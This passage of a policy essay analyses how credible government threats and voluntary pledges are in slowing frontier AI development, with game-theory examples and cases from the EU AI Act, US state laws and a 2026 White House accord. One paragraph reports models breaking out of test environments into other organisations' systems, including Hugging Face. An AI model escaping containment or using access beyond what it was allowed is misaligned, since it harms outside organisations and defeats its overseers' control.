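The first bracket is the effect of the policy from the day it applies. The rest is its effect on what people did earlier because they expected it. By the day the policy applies, *x*₁ is in the past, so a government that is free to choose again sets only the first bracket to zero. Its new choice matches its original one only if expecting the policy didn't change anyone's earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour didn't matter. Better information or more far-sighted officials don't remove the problem, because it arises even when the government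 knows exactly what its policies will do.

A government's promise or threat can affect how cautiously AI developers plan their next models, even before it is carried out. Suppose a government announces that in two years it will fine any developer that releases a frontier model without six months of testing.

1. The government wants developers to hire testers and plan slower releases now.
2. Over the two years, developers build data centres that pay off only if new models come out quickly. Voters and businesses come to depend on the products, and a foreign rival gets within a few months of the leaders.
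3. On the enforcement date, it is too late to change what developers did in those two years. Enforcing the rule would disrupt services and help the foreign rival, so postponing it looks better.
4. Developers expected this from the start, so they never hired the testers. This makes enforcement even more disruptive, since nobody is ready to comply.

Developers can also deliberately give a government more to lose by enforcing its rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, in which a company's last move is to leave the market. A government that expects this may tolerate some evasion.

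### What falling credibility does to the race

Suppose that on the enforcement date, imposing the fine would cost the government *L* more than it gains, and backing down would cost it *k* in votes, legal trouble or reputation. It imposes the fine if *k* is greater than *L*. Developers know *k* but not *L*, which they think is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. The threat's credibility is then *k*/8. With a fine of 10, the two-developer example gives these results:

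| Cost of backing down | Credibility | Expected penalty | What the developers do | Fine needed to make both hold for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | Both hold and get 6 each | More than 8 |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 3 | Each holds if it gives its rival more than a 50% chance of holding | More than 13.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | Both go fast and get 4 each before any fine | More than 26.7 |

The fine is the same in all three rows. The difference between them could be who is in office, since the government that introduced a rule usually loses more by dropping it than a successor that opposed it. Judging by the last column, the government can make up for low credibility with a larger fine, but only up to a point. Imposing a fine large enough to endanger a major developer also does the government more harm, so *L* rises and credibility falls further.

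A threat's credibility may also depend on how many developers break the rule. If only one goes fast, the government can block its model and customers can switch to the other developer's. If both go fast, blocking both models leaves customers with neither. Suppose developers put the chance of a fine at 50% for a lone offender and 20% for each if both offend. Going fast now brings 8 − 5 = 3 against a rival that holds, less than the 6 from holding. It brings 4 − 2 = 2 against a rival that goes fast, more than the 0 from holding. The developers are back in an assurance game, even though a 50% chance of a fine in both cases would have stopped the race. A regulator might therefore do best to act against the first offender, before others join it.

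### Promises of light regulation

A government can also fail to keep a promise to leave developers alone. In Kydland and Prescott's second example, a government promises inventors patents so that they will invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it. Similarly, a government might promise AI developers few rules so that they will invest. If a serious accident then leads voters to demand action, strict rules become the best policy, even for officials who made the promise sincerely.

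Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will earn 14 under light rules or 6 under strict ones. It is worth building only if the chance of strict rules is below 50%. Suppose too that an accident by any developer leads to strict rules for all of them, and that each developer has an independent 10% chance of causing one during the life of the data centre. The chance of strict rules is 41% with five developers, so the data centre is worth building, but 52% with seven, so it isn't. In that case, a developer may prefer investments that pay off quickly, which could mean releasing models sooner.

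A similar reversal happened in the United States in 2026, though there had been no accident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration that had consistently favoured deregulation since January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, then said the administration was considering an order that would put such models through a process before release. The order that followed in June was voluntary, but on 12 June the government imposed its export restrictions on Mythos and Fable.

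The administration had never promised to leave every model alone, so this broke an expectation more than a promise. The administration could have reduced the surprise by announcing in advance which capabilities would lead to which restrictions. Developers get less from a promise with stated exceptions, but they have more reason to believe it.

### Institutions that restrain governments

Much of the evidence on regulatory commitment comes from utilities. A telephone company can't move its cables once it has laid them, so the government is then tempted to force its prices down. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures worked satisfactorily as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily.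 Without such restraints, companies did not make long-term investments. Some countries established them even in unfavourable conditions, though this could require inflexible rules. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from their work that the details of incentives, such as prices and subsidies, matter mainly once these restraints are in place.

Five case studies can't show how strong the effect is. Telephone companies also differ from AI developers in that they feared the government would be harsher than it had promised, whereas AI developers can often expect it to be more lenient than it threatened. Restraints on officials help in both cases because they make it harder for the government to depart from its announced policy in either direction.

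Passing a statute is the most obvious way to commit. An American president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. Schelling noted that American negotiators can hold firmer abroad when a law limits what they can concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it. Courts also strengthen commitments. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attributed British regulatory commitment to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, which protected commitments when officials changed. The drawback of a statute is that correcting a mistake takes as long as giving in to pressure, which can be a serious problem in a field where leads last only months.

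A government can make its promises and threats more believable by creating an independent agency, which puts enforcement in the hands of officials who don't face voters and whose standing depends on applying the rules. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Europe had only a few independent regulators in the early 1980s and many by the end of the century. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that governments created them partly to make their commitments credible when they privatised utilities, and partly to protect their policies from later governments. But industry may still influence an agency that doesn't answer to voters. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and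 so prevented it from enforcing European data protection law.

Automatic triggers go further by removing the official's choice. Schelling mentions numbered traffic tickets that police officers can't erase. Once the officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. A law could similarly suspend the release of any model that reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous knowledge. But the score may be a worse measure of danger than legislators thought. For example, a trigger based on the quick biology tests that Anthropic found inconclusive could have blocked models without good reason.

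Published thresholds leave officials some choice but let outsiders see when they fail to act. The current American state bills that CSIS compared define a catastrophe by numbers, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and many apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer can stay just below the computing threshold, and better training methods may produce dangerous models below it. European law closes this gap by letting regulators add smaller models that pose a systemic risk, but this restores some of the discretion that the threshold removed.

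Enforcement staff matter because a regulator can't punish violations it doesn't find. If it would penalise half of the violations it finds, but finds only 30% of them, the credibility of its threat is 15%. Hiring enough inspectors to find 60% would double this to 30%. This method sacrifices the least flexibility, since inspectors can enforce a revised rule as easily as the original. But it costs money, and a later government can cut the budget.

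A government can build a reputation for carrying out its threats without creating a new institution. If it punishes the first offender, even when doing so hurts its own interests, its later threats become more believable. Schelling stressed that this works only when both the threat and the outcome are public. It also works better for a government that expects to stay in office, because one that is about to leave gains little from being feared later. Concern for its reputation can also lead a government to enforce a rule that it knows is out of date.

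How tightly a government should bind itself depends on how quickly its knowledge becomes outdated. Suppose a binding rule does 4 units of good if it still makes sense on the enforcement date and 12 units of harm if it doesn't. Binding is worthwhile only if the chance of the rule being outdated by then is below 25%. If this chance starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points a year, a government should not bind itself more than two and a half years ahead. For AI, this is an argument for short commitments that the government must regularly renew, and for spending on inspectors, rather than for detailed rules that nobody can change.

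### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set different starting dates for different duties. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

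According to Cooley, another law firm, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The postponement seems to fit the account of time inconsistency closely, since the EU announced strict rules and then backed down as the date approached and compliance looked costly.

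There is a good case that this was a sound correction. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late standards and delays in setting up national supervision made the burden heavier than expected. Enforcing the duties on time would have cost companies money without clarifying what a safe system looks like. Legislators also made the change through the ordinary legislative procedure and gave public reasons, which is very different from the arbitrary action that Levy and Spiller considered harmful.

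How much credibility the EU lost by postponing its rules depends on whether outsiders could check its reasons. Suppose developers think there is a 60% chance that a government is firm, meaning that it postpones rules only for good reasons, which arise 20% of the time. A weak government postpones 80% of the time. If developers see a postponement and can't judge the reason, their estimate of the chance that the government is firm falls from 60% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%. If they can see that the reason was good enough that either kind of government would have postponed, their estimate stays at 60%.

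Missing standards are easy to check, which supports the EU's case for postponement. The delay in setting up national authorities supports it less, because governments were responsible for setting them up. A government that wants to retreat can neglect the preparations and then cite the lack of preparation as a reason to delay. Postponement also penalises companies that got ready on time, and they may wait longer to prepare next time.

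Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed new dates over dates tied to the publication of standards, and advises companies not to expect another extension. Fixed dates have an advantage, because if the duties began only when the standards were ready, any company that helped to write them would gain by working slowly. The old date was also fixed and was still postponed, but a second postponement for the same reason would be much harder to defend.

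The direct effect on frontier developers was probably small, because these duties mostly concern particular uses of AI. The law firm Cooley advised companies to keep preparing. This may mean some were tempted to stop, but law firms also have a commercial reason to give such advice. It is unclear whether the postponement led any developer to release a frontier model earlier.

### The EU's powers over frontier models

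The EU delayed some of the AI rules it had threatened to enforce, but not those for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. These rules had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent also started on time, on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

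The largest possible fine is 3% of a year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth. If a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 20%, each day that compliance delayed it would cost a fifth of a day's revenue. Leaving aside the value of being ahead of rivals, a developer that was certain of the maximum fine would accept a delay of up to 55 days to avoid it. At a credibility of 50% it would accept 27 days, at 30% about 16, and at 15% only eight. Losing access to the market could cost far more. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, a six-month ban would cost it over 36 days of total revenue. But a ban would deprive European customers of the model, so the EU might be more reluctant to impose one than to issue a fine.

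The capacity to enforce the rules was limited at first. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amending law's preamble says the Commission should give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, adequate staff and money, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The office is also part of the Commission, which had proposed the postponement, rather than an independent agency.

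The AI Office nevertheless began work quickly. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hardwareluxx published *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

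These requests exposed a gap in the threat. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some legal experts think it doesn't cover the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagreed, saying the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Schelling thought an opponent could use this kind of ambiguity to undo a commitment. Even on the official's reading, a developer that trains a model and uses it internally without incident has little to fear from these powers. The powers are more likely to affect when a model reaches European customers than when its training starts.

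There is some evidence that European law affects model releases. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe and cited legal uncertainty. Their report predates the new powers, so it doesn't show that the powers changed anything. It does suggest that unclear rules can hold back a release even when developers doubt they will be fined.

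### The revoked executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on managing the risks of AI lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order was easy to abandon because revoking it required no vote in Congress and Trump lost little by dropping a policy he had campaigned against.

A developer could account for the possible revocation of the order before the election. Suppose it estimated a 50% chance of a new president, a 90% chance that a new president would revoke the order, and a 50% chance that officials would enforce the order if it survived. The order would have a 55% chance of surviving, so the credibility of its requirements after the election would be about 28%. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration affects expectations immediately. Expectations can change even earlier if people see the new administration coming.

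Some developers kept sharing their models with the government after the revocation. By mid-2026 the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. These agreements let officials test models before release. The new agreements coincided with the concern over Mythos, so they may reflect fear of new rules more than any lasting effect of the old order. They also don't show whether developers spent more or less time on testing after January 2025.

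### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

American states have made their own threats, and the strictest failed before taking effect. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required a "kill switch" that could shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both bills before they became law, but Illinois approved a bill that includes it, SB 315, in 2026.

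CSIS observes that the modest bills, which resemble what the industry already does, became law while the most demanding ones did not. This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants to slow a race. Developers are likely to believe that a state will enforce a law that demands little of them, but such a law also gives them little reason to change their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had published safety frameworks years before SB 53 required them to. A duty to publish a framework also doesn't guarantee that its contents stay strict. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause five months after Newsom signed the law.

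Several enforcers can make a threat more credible than one. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each had a 15% chance of fining a developer 10 for going fast. One of these threats wouldn't stop the race in the two-developer example, but all three together would, because the expected penalty would be 4.5. Preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws on the same matter, would remove all three threats at once. If developers thought there was a 60% chance of preemption before any state acted, the expected penalty would fall to 1.8 and they would race again. The campaign for preemption could therefore affect developers even if it never succeeds. The actual state laws mostly punish failure to disclose, so they probably affect speed much less than this example implies.

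The campaign against state AI laws has itself struggled to become credible. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on such laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, as FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* recounts. In December Trump issued an order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois later approved a law that was stricter in one important respect, though the order may have discouraged other states.

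In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state laws it considered burdensome with a light national framework. This promised developers fewer rules, but the president could not keep the promise alone. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, written after the Senate vote, argued that a future attempt would probably need 60 votes. Democrats would demand exceptions on child safety and other matters, and each exception would lose Republican votes. The article proposed a narrower deal in which federal rules on frontier safety would replace only the state rules on that subject. Such a law would be harder to reverse than an executive order, so developers would have more reason to plan around it.

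It is unclear whether any of this changed how fast developers trained or released frontier models. CSIS compared what the laws require, which can't answer that question. Companies also influenced legislators. While states were debating these bills, Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law, which it intended to inform them. A developer's compliance with a law it helped to shape is very weak evidence about whether the threat of punishment worked.

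## The threat of future law and voluntary restraint

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to prevent a new law. Economists call the prospect of such a law a background threat. A government can make this threat with very little effort, since it requires no inspectors or vote.

The American video game industry responded to such a threat in the 1990s. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games. They then proposed a federal ratings commission, which they were willing to drop if the industry produced an acceptable system of its own. The industry launched a ratings board in September 1994, and Congress never passed the bill. The board put labels on violent games but didn't stop companies from making them.

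### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms expect that legislators may pass a law.
2. The law would cost firms more than restraining themselves.
3. If firms restrain themselves, the law becomes less likely or milder.
4. So firms restrain themselves.

The threat of a law may not lead AI developers to restrain themselves. They may not expect one, since the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts. Some developers also want a law. In November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on the whole industry. A developer in an assurance game gains from a law that makes its rivals hold back too, so it would have no reason to restrain itself to prevent that law.

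Voluntary restraint can also make a law more likely, because it shows legislators that companies can operate under the same limits. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks like those OpenAI and Anthropic had already published voluntarily. This example fits the third premise only in that the law was mild.

Even if all the premises hold, lobbying may be a cheaper way to stop the law than safety work. If a lobbying campaign that costs 10 lowers the chance of a law as much as safety work that costs 25, a firm that cares only about profit will pay for the campaign.

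### How much restraint a threat can buy

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with probability *p*. In its simplest form, the firm accepts if

cost of the voluntary measure < *p* × cost of the law.

If a firm sees a 0.3 chance of a law that would cost it 100, it will accept restraint that costs up to 30.

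The government also compares the agreement with waiting. Suppose the law would be worth 200 to the public. A 30% chance of it is worth 60, so both sides gain from any measure that costs the firm less than 30 and is worth more than 60 to the public. If several measures qualify, the choice depends on who has more bargaining power. A powerful firm can offer a measure worth just over 60, even though the law would have been worth 200. Segerson and Miceli conclude that a weak threat and a weak regulator can lead to an agreement that protects the environment too little.

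The simple condition assumes that restraint removes the threat completely. If restraint only lowers the chance of the law from 30% to 20%, it is worth 10 to the firm instead of 30. If restraint also halves the cost of the law that might still pass, from 100 to 50, it is worth 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 20.

This condition may explain why background threats often lead to new procedures instead of delays. Suppose an outside auditor would cost a developer 5, a new board committee 1, and a six-week delay 50, mostly because a rival would catch up. A developer willing to spend 30 to avoid the law will offer the auditor and the committee. Legislators would have to raise the law's probability above 50% to get the delay, and they may not try if they can't tell how much safety an auditor adds.

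### Voters who organise and firms that free-ride

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the threat as coming from consumers, who can get a law passed only if they organise, which is costly. Firms can prevent this by cleaning up just enough that organising is no longer worthwhile. If the law would bring consumers a benefit of 50 and organising costs 30, firms need to provide slightly more than 20 themselves. If organising costs only 10, they must provide more than 40, and may decide that preventing the law is not worth it. Self-regulation can leave both sides better off because nobody pays for the political fight, although consumers get less protection than the law would have given them.

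Maxwell and colleagues tested this theory on toxic emissions in American states around 1990. Emissions fell faster where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This result supports it, but states with many conservationists may differ in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce existing rules.

In this model, developers have little to fear from public opinion unless people organise or vote on the issue. This applies even to a majority view, such as that of the 64% of American adults who thought AI was developing "too fast" in a poll cited by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

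When there are several developers, each has an incentive to leave restraint to the others. Suppose five developers face a 30% chance of a law that would cost each of them 100. Restraint costs a developer 20 and lowers the chance of the law by six percentage points. If all five restrain themselves, the threat disappears, and each avoids an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 20, for a net gain of 10. But a developer's own restraint reduces its expected loss by only 6 and costs it 20, so none of them restrains itself.

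Legislators can reduce free-riding by setting a minimum number of participants. If they will drop the bill only when at least three of the five developers hold back, three may do so. Each of the three knows that the threat would return if it stopped holding back, so it pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 30, while the other two pay nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2008), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found this kind of outcome in a model of pollution targets for a whole industry. If legislators require all five to hold back, nobody can free-ride, but one refusal would bring back the bill. In a race, developers that don't hold back also gain market share from those that do, which makes even a group of three harder to sustain.

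### Threats as a substitute for rules

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2008) treats legislators' threats as a form of regulation. A committee chair who announces a bill can change an industry's conduct without winning a vote, and the threat may work even when most such bills fail. Threats save legislators time, but the industry's restraint can fade once they turn to another subject.

Agencies make similar threats through speeches, warning letters and private meetings. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends them for industries that are changing quickly. An agency that writes a rule too early may lock a mistake into law for years, whereas it can easily revise or drop a threat. Wu considers threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where the agency knows enough to write a rule. His argument fits AI well because the industry is changing quickly. The main objection is that companies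 can seldom challenge an informal threat in court, so an official can demand something that the law doesn't allow. Threats are also less credible when the agency can easily drop them.

### Punishing only those who break a pledge

A government could let each developer choose whether to make a safety pledge and punish only those that break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added this option to the earlier race model. In the earlier model, punishing all unsafe behaviour reduced useful innovation when the risk was low, so a regulator had to know the risk in advance.

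In the new version, two developers can each pledge to be safe before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a developer pledges and then cuts corners, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also slows itself. A developer that refuses to pledge can cut corners without punishment.

The pledge protects careful developers because they don't have to be careful against a rival that has refused. Take a short race in which cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, and let *r* be the chance that doing so causes a disaster. Leaving out small terms, and measuring payoffs as shares of the prize per round:

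- two developers that pledge and keep their word get 0.5 each;
- if either refuses, both cut corners and get 0.75 × (1 − *r*) each.

Pledging is therefore better for developers when *r* is above 33%, the same point at which safety becomes better for them as a group. Without pledges, safe behaviour spreads only when *r* is above 78%. If *r* is 60%, developers get 0.5 by pledging and 0.3 by refusing. If *r* is 10%, they get 0.675 by refusing, so they don't pledge, and innovation continues. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk, as long as the developers do.

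The result depends on punishing cheats severely enough. When *r* is 60%, an unpunished cheat gets 0.6 against a partner that keeps its word, more than the 0.5 it would get by being honest. If an institution cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the honest partner wins instead. In Han and colleagues' simulations, some cheats survived when punishing them was expensive compared with its effect.

Unlike the pledge in this model, real pledges involve more than two companies. A developer that has pledged safety to five rivals would break its word to them if it cut corners to compete with a sixth that hasn't pledged. Han and colleagues expect their results to hold in larger groups but leave pledges among many developers to future work. The model also assumes that someone can see who cut corners, and its measure of welfare again excludes harm to the public.

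### How a weak standard can lower safety

A government undecided between a strict law and none might compromise on a weak standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak standard can make products less safe than no standard. Their model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts it and sells the product. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

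Suppose each unit of safety adds 4 to revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because 2*x* − *x*² is highest at *x* = 1. The product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose a law forbids the specialist to sell any product with a safety level below 1.6. The developer can then stop contributing to safety, since the specialist will have to bring the product up to 1.6 anyway. The developer loses 0.8 in revenue but saves a cost of 1, so it earns 3.2. The specialist earns only 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, but this is better than leaving the market. The law has lowered safety from 2 to 1.6. In this example, any required level between 1.5 and 2 also lowers safety, while a level below 1.5 has no effect.

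A strong safety standard for both companies can make both richer. If the developer must add at least 2 units of safety and the final product must reach 4, each company adds 2 and earns 8 − 4 = 4, compared with 3 without regulation. Each would have been willing to add more safety from the start if it had been sure the other would too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak standards for specialists backfire for a broad class of cost functions, as long as the market already rewards some spending on both safety and performance. Standards that apply only to the general-purpose developer don't have this problem, so it is a greater concern for laws on particular uses of AI, such as the EU's postponed high-risk rules, than for pledges by frontier developers. Their mathematical model doesn't include release dates, but a developer that leaves safety work to its customers could probably release its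 AI models sooner.

### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

Some of the best evidence on voluntary programmes comes from pollution. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined this "33/50" programme, and total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

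The programme may not have caused the fall. The baseline year was three years before the launch, so companies had made some of the cuts before anyone asked them to. Companies that stayed out of the programme also cut their releases, and those that joined may have been planning cuts already.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, first estimated what made chemical companies likely to join, to try to correct for the fact that participation was voluntary. They found that the programme reduced participants' releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993, and that companies joined partly to avoid the costs of mandatory rules. But Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, studied a wider group of companies and attributed most of the decline to a trend that had begun before the programme.

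Two of the 17 chemicals were ozone-depleting substances that the law was already phasing out. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded these two and found no reduction in several important industries. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) compared similar plants inside and outside the programme and again found an effect, even without the two chemicals.

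The programme probably had some effect, but much less than the headline figure of 50%. Researchers could compare participants with other companies because American factories must report their toxic releases every year to a public register. AI pledges are harder to evaluate because nobody keeps a comparable public record of how much AI developers test their models or how long they wait before using them.

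### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The only promise about the timing of training or release was that testing would come before release.

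In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A low score may mean that a company kept its promise but didn't publish the evidence. This is especially likely for security, since describing defences in detail can help thieves. The study also has no scores from before the pledges, so it can't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Still, the companies had little reason to prove they were keeping their promises if nobody penalised silence.

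The commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 could have affected pace more directly. Sixteen companies, and later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define the levels at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies, so eight of the 20 had apparently not kept the promise to publish, which is the easiest to check. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft when the deadline passed.

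The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The published frameworks nevertheless gave legislators a template for SB 53, so the pledges may have affected later law more than any release date.

### The EU code of practice and Meta's refusal

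The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under an existing law, the AI Act. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, *p* (the probability of legislation) was close to 1 for the basic duties, so signing could be worthwhile even if it was expensive. The uncertainty was about how strictly the EU would enforce those duties.

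By the start of August 2025, 26 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer signed.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show compliance in its own way and can expect more questions from regulators. It apparently judged this less burdensome than the code's extra requirements. A company may also refuse to sign in the hope of weakening a code before enforcement begins, and that motive is hard to distinguish from a sincere objection.

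The code's safety chapter asks developers to assess serious risks, report on them and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This could delay a release if an assessment takes longer than expected or finds a problem. But signing doesn't commit a developer to a fixed waiting period, and most of the large signatories already had safety frameworks.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt:

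1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work and make sure that problems are fixed.

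The accord leaves many details to the companies, which will meet regularly to agree on standards. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe one method of testing. A developer could therefore satisfy its auditor with controls that another developer would consider weak.

The text contains only a faint threat of law. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories allow that turning the four steps into law could be sensible later, as AI develops. This is more a signal than a threat, because failing to comply carries no penalty. Companies could even expect good compliance to make a law more likely, since it would show that the four steps work. They can also infer that a future law might require only what they have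 already promised. Such a law would add almost no burden, so fear of it gives them no reason to do more. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as containing many of the same principles.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but it describes enforcement as an open question. Those involved disagreed about what the accord was for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Developers who believe Sacks's account will think a stricter law has become less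 likely, while those who believe Amodei's may think it has become more likely.

Progress since then has been mostly organisational. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October. Its members met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, three months after the signing, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce their controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

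Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. Deadlines make failure easier to notice because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, though they can't easily tell whether the auditor has enough access to find problems.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the pledge?

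The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices and has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* explains. The same power could give the accord some legal force. If a company says publicly that independent auditors check its models when they don't, the FTC could argue that it has misled its customers. The accord would then resemble Han and colleagues' model, in which an institution punishes only those that break a pledge.

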